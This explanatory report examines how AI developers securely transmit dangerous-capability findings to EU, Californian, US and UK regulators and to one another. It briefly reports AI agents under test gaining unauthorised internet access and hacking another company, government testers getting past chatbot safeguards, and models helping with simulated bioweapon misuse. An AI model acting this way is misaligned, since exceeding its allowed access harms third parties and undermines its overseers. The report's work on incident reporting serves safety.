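In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can ask a developer to mark its secrets. Under Article 9, it may set a deadline for the developer to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a version with the secrets removed, and describe each removed passage without revealing its contents. If the developer does not do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. DG Competition has a separate secure workspace, eConfidentiality, for negotiating such claims. The regulation does not require a similar workspace for AI cases.

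The work is much easier if the developer prepares for it when writing the report. In the Friday document, the conclusion, scores, tasks, transcripts and method could each go in a separate file with its own confidentiality note. A safety team that mixes them on every page may have to separate them under time pressure, months after the people who wrote the report have moved on.

If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds that an overriding interest requires disclosure, it must warn the developer, which has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision to disclose the material, but must wait at least another week before disclosing it. Two weeks may be enough for the developer to go to court, but not to change a model's safeguards against a method that the Commission is about to disclose.

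Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a case that could lead to a fine agrees that others may receive access to them under Article 8. A company that is not under investigation might therefore send a summary instead of the full transcripts, or send nothing unless the Commission compels it.

### Signatures, receipts and malicious code

Article 14 requires documents sent to or from the Commission under the regulation to be transmitted digitally, but it does not name EU SEND. It leaves the technical details to specifications that the Commission may publish and update, so the Commission can switch platforms without amending the law.

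Every document needs at least one qualified electronic signature, the strictest kind in EU law, which requires a certificate from a supervised provider. When a developer replies to preliminary findings, it must also supply written proof that the people submitting the reply are authorised to act for it. Both take time to arrange, and the Commission may allow as little as 21 days for the reply, so a safety lead in California who has never needed a qualified signature should get one before a case begins.

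A document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement, not on the day of the upload. It does not count as received if the Commission cannot use the file, cannot verify the signature or finds malicious software in it. The Commission then has to tell the sender promptly and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

The rule on malicious software makes sense for merger filings, but it makes the results of an AI model's hacking tests hard to send. A finding that a model can break into networks may include the attack code the model wrote, which a working scanner will flag. The developer could send an image of the code or describe it in words, but then the Commission's experts could not run it to check the claim. It would be better for the developer and the Commission to agree beforehand on a separate, isolated system for such files.

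If digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the regulation also allows developers to send documents by registered post or, if that fails too, deliver them by hand. With this official fallback, developers have one less excuse to send a finding to somebody's personal email account. But registered post is too slow for a finding that the Commission needs the same day.

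## How do developers report to California, the US federal government and the UK?

California requires the largest AI developers to report to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and gives them a web portal to do it. The US federal government and the UK rely mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation, and their own staff test many of the models. In those cases, the government may produce the most sensitive material and send it to the developer.

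### What does California require?

In California, the reporting duties come from the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Its strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these companies must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

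A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. SB 53 does not define "internal use". *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), from the legal blog Inside Global Tech, suggests that it may refer to updating or modifying a model, but it could also mean staff using an unreleased model in their own work.

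The Friday finding concerns a model due for release the following week. By the release date, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results on its website. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. If staff are already using the model and the developer has assessed the risks of that use, it must also send Cal OES a summary of that assessment.

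SB 53 does not require the developer to send Cal OES the 40 pages. The developer would probably submit its conclusion and perhaps some scores through the portal, and keep the tasks, transcripts and elicitation method. A leak from Cal OES would therefore do less damage than a leak of a full model report from the European Commission's platform, but officials could not verify the conclusion from the summary alone.

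Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force, within 24 hours. The most urgent reports can therefore go to an agency that has never exchanged encrypted messages with the developer.

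### One portal for developers and the public

Cal OES's portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives developers and the public the same link and QR code. The Legislature asked for two mechanisms, one for reporting incidents and another for submitting risk summaries confidentially, and the link may lead to separate forms. Cal OES describes the portal as secure, but the page gives no details of encryption, sign-in or identity checks, though the portal may have all three.

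Public reporting is useful because an outsider may notice an incident before the developer does. But unless the portal checks identities, someone could submit a false summary in a developer's name, for instance to trigger an investigation of a competitor. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public, so its staff have to tell the two apart. SB 53 prescribes no method for doing so. The Act's penalty for false statements, up to $1 million per violation, applies to large developers, not to people impersonating them.

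The number of genuine reports should be small enough to check by hand. If ten companies each sent four risk summaries a year, Cal OES would receive 40, and an official could confirm each by phoning a contact agreed in advance. Registering developers beforehand, as the European Commission's document platform does, would make most of the calls unnecessary.

If a developer uploaded its summary to a fake portal, Cal OES would not know that the summary existed. A QR code makes this mistake more likely because people tend to scan one without checking the address it opens. The developer's safety lead should save the portal's address from Cal OES's website and always use that. If Cal OES also agreed to confirm every submission by phone, the safety lead would know that something was wrong when no call came, though only after uploading the summary.

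### Who can read a report in California?

SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit access to reports related to internal use to "only personnel with a specific need to know" and to protect them from unauthorised access, but leaves the technical measures to the office. The rule would cover the quarterly summaries and probably any incident during internal use. The Act sets no equivalent rule for incidents involving a model already on sale.

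Risk summaries, incident reports and reports from employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, late amendments removed risk assessments for internal use from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The Legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption does not address court orders.

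Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) noted that legislators may receive redacted copies. But the need-to-know rule applies only to Cal OES, so the security of a copy in a legislator's office depends on that office's own mail system and staff. SB 53 does not list the risk summaries among the documents that officials may share this way.

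From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Anonymity may be hard with so few developers. If one company has a widely reported accident and the annual count is one, readers will know whose incident it was.

### Plans to send California more

The portal may have received very few reports so far. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised internet access and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Mission Local (2026), a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

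On September 18, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to recommend how to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents. Their recommendations came out in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would expand incident reporting and cut its deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

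The most important recommendation for security is that licensed outside testers give state regulators their unredacted findings, as reported in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. These findings could contain transcripts and methods, which Cal OES does not currently have to receive, and they would come from testing organisations as well as developers. California would need to register those testers, decide which officials may open each part, and probably build a more secure channel than a publicly accessible portal. The recommendations need the Legislature's approval, so the state has time to design the channel before it receives any transcripts.

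*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. If Cal OES doesn't sort reports by sensitivity when they arrive, a report of a minor fault and a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could end up in the same queue, where the same staff can read both.

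New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the two laws with California's. A developer could therefore have to report one incident to all three states. Each report is another copy that someone could steal. The developer should also test each state's channel before it has a deadline to meet.

### Federal testers and the models they borrow

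In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to it regularly, including on safety test results. The federal arrangements now in use are voluntary. Most known exchanges go through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The companies supplied versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

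In these tests, a developer gives CAISI temporary access to a model instead of sending a document. Someone who stole a tester's login to a version with reduced safeguards could ask it new questions, which would be worse than stealing one transcript. The login should therefore be protected to the same standard as the most dangerous parts of a finding, with a hardware key that nobody can copy. One advantage over sending a file is that the developer can close the account when the test ends.

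CAISI then has to tell the developer what it found. Its report might contain transcripts of the model helping with an attack, so the developer's staff need their own authentication and access controls.

### How classification protects a finding and withholds it

The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. The US government classifies information if its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it, and they must use approved systems, which are usually cut off from the public internet.

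Classifying the Friday document would protect it from many kinds of leak. The testers would not send the finding by ordinary email, so it could not go to the wrong address or sit in a compromised mailbox. An impostor would need to get past guards and identity checks as well as a sign-in page. Classified information is also exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests. The main remaining danger would be an insider with a clearance, though any copy the developer keeps on its own network is only as safe as that network.

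The same rules can keep a finding from the people who have to act on it. Suppose CAISI discovers in a classified test that the Friday model supplies a missing step in making a pathogen. If the developer's safety lead has no clearance, CAISI cannot show them the transcript and might say only that the model failed a biology test. The developer's engineers would have to guess which questions produced the dangerous answer. They might block harmless biology questions while the model still gives the dangerous answer.

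A developer could request security clearances for a few staff, but the process often takes months. The US also generally grants clearances only to its citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Even a cleared employee could not explain a classified finding to uncleared colleagues, who would have to change the model without knowing exactly why.

It would help if CAISI wrote two versions of each result. The classified version would contain the transcripts and method. The engineers would get an unclassified version describing what type of request to block and how serious the problem was. CAISI and the developer would need to agree before the test on how much the unclassified version may contain, because officials under time pressure are likely to leave out anything they aren't sure they can release.

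Federal contracts could also limit what developers report to California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If such a contract forbade disclosing a test result, the developer might be able to leave it out of its summary to Cal OES.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for the reviews by the start of August, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose that a review took place, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted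 its Astra model.

The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release details. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how companies send their material, which agencies receive it or how long those agencies keep it. A company deciding whether to take part should ask about all three before it grants access.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the federal Freedom of Information Act and sued to obtain it. The government released 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of them were redacted. The first page shows little except that two senior White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

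The pages contain almost nothing about how the government handles developers' submissions. The government withheld nearly everything about its own policy, so it would probably resist releasing a company's test results at least as firmly. Federal law also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from required disclosure.

That protection is less certain than California's. SB 53 specifically exempts developers' reports, while a federal agency must show that withheld material fits a general exemption, and a judge can disagree. Protect Democracy was continuing its lawsuit and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases. A developer that sends documents to the federal government should mark the confidential parts and ask for notice before any release. Documents are safest if the government never stores them, which is another reason to let testers read transcripts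 on the developer's own system.

### The UK institute and its foreign counterparts

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models itself. In 2025 Thurnherr described it and its US counterpart as relying on companies' cooperation for access to models, so either would risk losing that access if it mishandled what it learned.

A British official who receives a finding may want to pass it on. The two institutes belonged to an international network whose members had agreed to share relevant research and test results "as appropriate". Thurnherr proposed sorting the information into three groups:

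| What the institutes should do | Examples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Low |
| Decide case by case | Early research, results for released models, risk forecasts, detailed test methods | Attackers learn from a leak, or developers object |
| Withhold from the network for now | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, company secrets | Rivals or hostile states benefit, and companies stop cooperating |

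Sharing can keep institutes with few staff from repeating one another's work, and companies benefit if governments do not all demand different tests. But Thurnherr warned against eliminating all duplication, because if every institute uses the same test, they may all miss the same danger.

A detailed report of a cyber incident could help foreign institutes prepare for the misuse of a stolen model, but it could also reveal weaknesses that the company has not repaired and make another theft easier. Thurnherr suggested that a less detailed version might be safe to share. An institute could also share information in the most restricted group with a single trusted ally instead of the whole network.

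The groups sort information by type and do not fully account for how detailed it is. "Results for an unreleased model" could mean one sentence or 30 pages of transcripts. Thurnherr acknowledged that the categories need subdividing. For the Friday finding, an institute might tell a close ally that the model had crossed a threshold and withhold the rest until the developer agreed to share it.

The developer can check the British official's identity and encrypt the finding to that person's key, but once the official has decrypted it, a colleague abroad may receive it through a weaker channel without the developer's knowledge. The developer and the institute should therefore agree beforehand which foreign bodies may receive each layer of the finding, and whether the institute must ask the developer first.

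### Should findings and test rules be secret?

A Semafor columnist defended the White House's decision not to publish its framework. He thought the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That could be valuable for cyberattack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. He also thought there was little to hide yet, because nobody can currently certify a model as safe.

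The critics mainly object to keeping the rules secret. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that secret terms and criteria invite corruption, abuse and avoidable mistakes. CBS News reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, another non-profit, also urged the White House to publish the framework. Semafor's columnist conceded part of this point, noting that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods.

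Separating the rules from the findings would resolve much of this disagreement. The government could publish who tests a model, what level of danger triggers action and how a company can appeal, without publishing a transcript or a private test question. Keeping the findings secret is easier to defend than keeping the rules secret. But the administration has reportedly gone further than withholding dangerous details, telling a body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

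In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published the results of covert tests of AI platforms but withheld the prompts and methods. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained usable information for an attack from each in less than 12 hours. GAO's detailed findings do not identify which platform produced each result.

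This showed the public how serious the problem was without providing instructions. It still carried the risk Shevlane and colleagues warn about, of revealing that something is possible, because attackers now know that a day's effort may be enough. But people had been publicly bypassing chatbots' safeguards for years, so attackers probably learned little from the report. A first report that a model can design a new pathogen would be more dangerous to publish, even without the method.

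Secrecy also affects who investigates an incident. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and from investigators it had let in, who agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local. If SB 53 had covered the attack, Cal OES would have received a report that legislators might see but journalists could not request. Officials would then have had a source they could question, but the public would still have depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

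The argument for secrecy is weakest for the security of the channel, because good encryption and sign-in methods do not depend on hiding how they work. Without revealing any report, Cal OES could say who holds the portal's encryption keys and how it verifies developers. Security specialists could then point out mistakes before an attacker found them.

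## How do AI developers share findings with one another?

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability or a flaw in its safeguards may also want to warn its competitors. Sharing is voluntary, so a company does it only when it thinks the warning is worth the secrets it reveals. Six large US developers have had a formal agreement on sharing since March 2025, but little is public about the channel they use.

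### Why warn a competitor?

The competitor may well have the same problem, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) often works on models from several companies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, mentions researchers who found a class of broadly applicable attacks on language models in 2023. If the Friday developer blocks such an attack only on its own model, the attacker can try another company's.

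When one developer warns others about a capability, those whose models are a few months behind can prepare biology tests and safeguards before their models reach the same level.

Companies find it easier to cooperate against outsiders. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three firms share information to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on a competitor's outputs without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment. US officials reportedly estimate that adversarial distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year. A company that reports a copier reveals little about its own weaknesses, so this cooperation doesn't prove that the same firms would tell each other about a biology finding.

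### Commercial secrets and competition law

O'Brien and colleagues found that the two main obstacles to sharing test results between companies are fear of leaking intellectual property and doubt about whether competition law allows such sharing.

Even a one-line warning can reveal commercial secrets. A rival that reads "Our new model has crossed the biology threshold" learns that a new model exists and roughly how capable it is. If the warning arrives on a Friday evening, the rival may also guess that the release is close. The rival might then cut safety work to catch up, as Shevlane and colleagues feared.

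Competition law restricts agreements between competitors, and some exchanges of information can lead to such agreements. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued a policy in 2014 that companies could generally share technical details of cybersecurity threats, as opposed to prices, customers or strategic plans. Reports of jailbreaks and malicious users fit that policy fairly well. Discussions of model capabilities and release dates are riskier because they come closer to coordinating products.

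A dangerous-capability finding can contain both kinds of information. The safety lead could reduce the legal risk by describing the attack and leaving out the model's name, its release date and any comparison with rival products. But a competitor needs some idea of how capable the model is to judge how soon it will face the same danger.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that any leading AI company with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the antitrust agencies are updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

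New guidelines would not stop a private plaintiff from suing. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow AI progress. The suit concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of test results, but it may still make company lawyers more cautious about both. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing statutes only partly protect agreements on pace.

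Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration. This review is far too slow for sharing a single urgent finding, but it would suit a standing arrangement.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its member firms signed the agreement, which covers three kinds of information:

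- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The Forum had already tried something smaller, helping Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

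The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a recipient may use a shared jailbreak to improve its own tests or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use an elicitation method to make its product more capable. This would be hard to police, because the same method might serve both safety and product development, and only the recipient's engineers would know how they had used it. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the members enforce it.

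The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, gives the fullest account of the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement. Members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It later said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

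This is the Forum's assessment of its own work, and the Forum gives no counts or example of a fixed flaw. It also doesn't say whether any company has warned the others about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, which would be the hardest test of the agreement.

Even less is public about the channel members use to share findings. The Forum's director called it private in a statement to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum says its legal and technical infrastructure supports secure, confidential exchange. It has not said whether members use email, a portal or a shared store, who holds the encryption keys, or how many employees at each company can open the findings. Checking identities should be easy because there are only six members and the people involved can meet. Controlling who sees a finding inside each company is probably harder,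 because the companies are very large.

The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership. It is also exploring how to share with governments, but worries that companies could create legal trouble for themselves by taking part. In California, for instance, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If a developer told the Forum about an incident on a Monday, that message would be evidence that it knew by that day. The Forum therefore wants lawmakers to ensure that voluntary sharing doesn't trigger reporting duties. Meserole also asked for clarity on export controls and on when agencies might have to publish what companies give them voluntarily.

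The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If that body collects test results, it will need its own secure channel.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results in August. OpenAI tested two Claude models on jailbreaks, invented facts and other problems. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, mainly for misaligned behaviour, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons.

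The models were already on sale, so the tests revealed nothing about upcoming products. But each company had transcripts of its rival's model behaving badly, and the rival needed those transcripts to fix the problem. The companies do not appear to have explained publicly how they exchanged the transcripts.

The tester also exposes its own questions in this kind of exercise, because it sends them to the rival's servers, where the rival may log them. It sends them through an API, the interface that lets one company's software use another's model.

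OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a legally binding agreement would give each company API access to the other's commercial models. Both would promise not to keep data from the tests. This would protect the test questions, but neither company could easily verify that the other had deleted its logs.

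Accounts differ on what became of the deal. Rai described the negotiations as continuing, while *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported two days later that the companies had dropped the deal at the contract stage. It would have covered only models already commercially available, so it would have excluded the Friday model until its release.

### A proposed early-warning system

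O'Brien and colleagues proposed that a US government office should receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to whoever can act on them. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research while developing the idea, which they call Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. "Dual-use" here means that a capability can help defenders as well as attackers. The process has five steps:

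1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, a testing company it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports to the central office, called the coordinator, through an online form. Finders outside the company also tell the developer.
3. The coordinator checks what kind of danger the report describes and how serious it is, then sends it to a working group led by the agency responsible. A cyber finding would go to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.
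4. The working group verifies the finding and decides who must act. It can bring in other agencies, AI companies and outsiders such as firms that make DNA to order. For the gravest threats, the matter goes to the National Security Council.
5. These defenders restrict the model, repair the weaknesses it could exploit or prepare other countermeasures, ideally before the capability becomes public.

At the fourth step, competitors would hear about the Friday finding from the government rather than the developer, and could then check whether their own models have the same capability. The coordinator could remove the developer's name and release date first, which would reduce the commercial and legal risks. Rivals might still guess who sent the report, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

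The paper illustrates the process with a hypothetical cyber case. A company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure, and reports the finding. CISA confirms the result, the company tightens security around the model, and agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

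The case works well because software can be patched. A biology finding may have no comparable fix, and defenders could need years to develop a vaccine or better screening of DNA orders. The finding would have to stay secret for much longer, while more people learned of it.

The proposal sets no deadline for reports on AI capabilities. The precedents it mentions are US rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident and federal agencies one hour. It estimates that the office would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year with about 15 staff and an initial annual budget of $8 million.

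O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to have extremely strong security and to collect only what it needs to sort reports. Known reporters could receive an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority and makes the reporters harder to impersonate. O'Brien and colleagues are less careful about how reports are passed on. They suggest that the coordinator could send reports to a whole working group at once, for example by mailing list, although they also mention more secure methods. With a mailing list, an intruder in any one member's mailbox would receive every report.

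The proposal has not become law, and no coordinator exists for some findings that now need one. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, Anthropic disclosed in late November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but alarmed cryptographers still formed an emergency review group. Anthropic's competitors could not have repaired the standards, so it was cryptographers who needed the warning, and they had to organise themselves after the discovery.

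### What software companies do with reports of flaws

The proposal borrows from vulnerability disclosure, the practice of privately telling a software company about a flaw so it can fix it before attackers find out. The reporter is often a stranger to the company, like a developer writing to an official for the first time.

Many companies publish a security contact, sometimes with a public encryption key. The 2022 standard security.txt puts this information in a small file at a fixed place on the company's website. Someone reporting a problem can then encrypt the report without first asking for a key.

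If the company doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many products, the reporter can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its web portal, VINCE, lets the reporter and the affected companies sign in and work on the same case. The center normally publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch is ready.

Reliable figures on how often reporters use the published keys, or how often the keys fail, are hard to find. The nearest evidence is the university study by Stransky and colleagues, which found very little encrypted email, but security researchers are much more familiar with keys than most university staff. One failure occurred in 2017, when Adobe's security team accidentally posted its private key on its website next to the public one and had to replace both.

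An AI developer could publish a key for its safety team in the same way. Anyone sending a full biology finding should still confirm the key by phone, because an attacker who can alter the website can replace the key.

Even an encrypted report is useful only if someone reads it. O'Brien and colleagues cite complaints that AI companies had too few staff to handle reports and unclear channels for receiving them. They recommend giving outsiders an explicit way to report dangerous capabilities, which could be added to a company's existing form for security flaws. Whoever reads the submissions would then pass those about capabilities to the right staff.

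The 45-day limit would be a poor precedent for AI findings. It pressures a company to release a patch, which makes the details much less useful to attackers. Publishing an elicitation method after 45 days could help attackers use every model that still has the capability.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams often use Traffic Light Protocol labels to show who else may see the information they share. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version of the protocol.

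| Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

In the Friday document, the developer might mark the threshold statement TLP:AMBER+STRICT and the transcripts TLP:RED. Plain TLP:AMBER would be a bad choice between AI developers because it lets recipients inform clients who need to know, and a large developer has many clients. TLP:RED can be too strict. If only one person at the rival company may see a jailbreak, that person must ask the sender for permission to show it to the engineers who have to block it.

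The labels rely on recipients to follow them. An email marked TLP:RED can be forwarded as easily as any other, and the protocol does not require encryption. It also doesn't cover how recipients may use the information, though the Forum's agreement does. A label still helps in the common case where an honest recipient doesn't know whether a colleague may read the file.

### Sixty-six pairs or one clearinghouse

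Suppose that the twelve companies with published safety frameworks wanted to send each other encrypted findings. Each would have to verify the keys of eleven others. Since one exchange serves both sides, the number of verified pairs is:

12 × 11 / 2 = 66

If 12 companies share findings through a clearinghouse, a central body that receives findings and passes them on, each company verifies only its link to that body, so there are 12 links. A 13th company would add one link, compared with 12 if the companies shared findings directly with one another. When a company replaces its key, only the clearinghouse has to check the new one, instead of all 11 other companies.

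The saving has a drawback, which is that a clearinghouse is a more attractive target for attackers than a single company. If each finding goes to three other companies, four of the twelve hold a copy, so an attacker who breaks into one company gets a third of the findings on average. Breaking into a clearinghouse that stores readable copies exposes all of them. The clearinghouse adds much less risk if every finding goes to every member anyway, because each member's archive already contains everything.

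A clearinghouse could also confirm which key belongs to which company without handling the findings. The companies would encrypt their messages and send them directly to each other. An intruder at the clearinghouse could not read those messages, but could hand out a false key and read later messages encrypted with it. Two companies could guard against that by comparing their keys over the phone before exchanging transcripts.

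In the proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, the coordinator's main job is to judge how urgent a finding is and who needs it, which it cannot do if it cannot read the finding. The developer could let the coordinator read the threshold statement and a short description of the danger. Once the coordinator has named the recipients, the developer would encrypt the transcripts and the method directly to them.

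## What protects a finding after the recipient has opened it?

Encrypting a transcript for the right official protects it only until that official opens it. The security of the readable copy then depends on the regulator's mail system, staff and archive, none of which the developer controls. In 2025 a US bank regulator discovered that somebody had been reading its officials' email for well over a year.

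### The breach of a bank regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 US banks. On February 11, 2025, a Microsoft security team warned it about unusual activity between staff mailboxes and a service account, an account used by software rather than a person. The account had administrator rights, so whoever controlled it could open officials' mailboxes without their passwords, codes or hardware keys. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) traced the sign-ins to a location associated with a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location.

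The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account. In its first public notice, on February 26, it reported only a "limited number" of affected accounts and no sign of harm to the financial sector. On April 8 it told Congress that the intrusion was a major incident and that the intruder had reached highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

The totals come from press reports. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) puts the breach at about 103 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, with access starting in May 2023. It cites a draft letter to Congress and people familiar with the matter. Tech Monitor reports that access began in June 2023 and involved "more than" 150,000 emails. On either date, the intruder had access for at least 20 months.

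Rodney Hood, then acting comptroller, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings". The second phrase suggests that someone inside the OCC may have noticed a weakness earlier. The OCC reset all credentials in its Microsoft environment and tightened oversight of the contractor that managed its email. Outside investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved into the OCC's other systems.

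Neither a stricter sign-in for officials nor transport encryption would have stopped this intruder. Portal delivery would have helped only if the portal had required more than an emailed code.

### Which banks stopped sending?

According to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025), the material banks send the OCC includes assessments of weaknesses in their own networks. It can also include National Security Letters, which may identify the targets of secret investigations. After the breach, some bank officials feared that the intruder had a guide to attacking them.

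JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic sharing with the OCC, according to people familiar with the matter. Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, adds Bank of America, citing media reports. Citigroup, which was under tighter supervision than its peers because of an OCC order, did not cut back on sharing. Robertson and colleagues could not establish what Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs had done.

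Supervision continued during the pause because OCC examiners working inside the banks kept their access to bank information. Lawyers and advisers quoted by Sagalow also discussed paper, flash drives and encrypted sharing platforms. The OCC already had two systems for exchanging files with banks, BankNet and Large File Transfer, but sensitive material still ended up in email. The OCC asked investigators to check both systems as a precaution.

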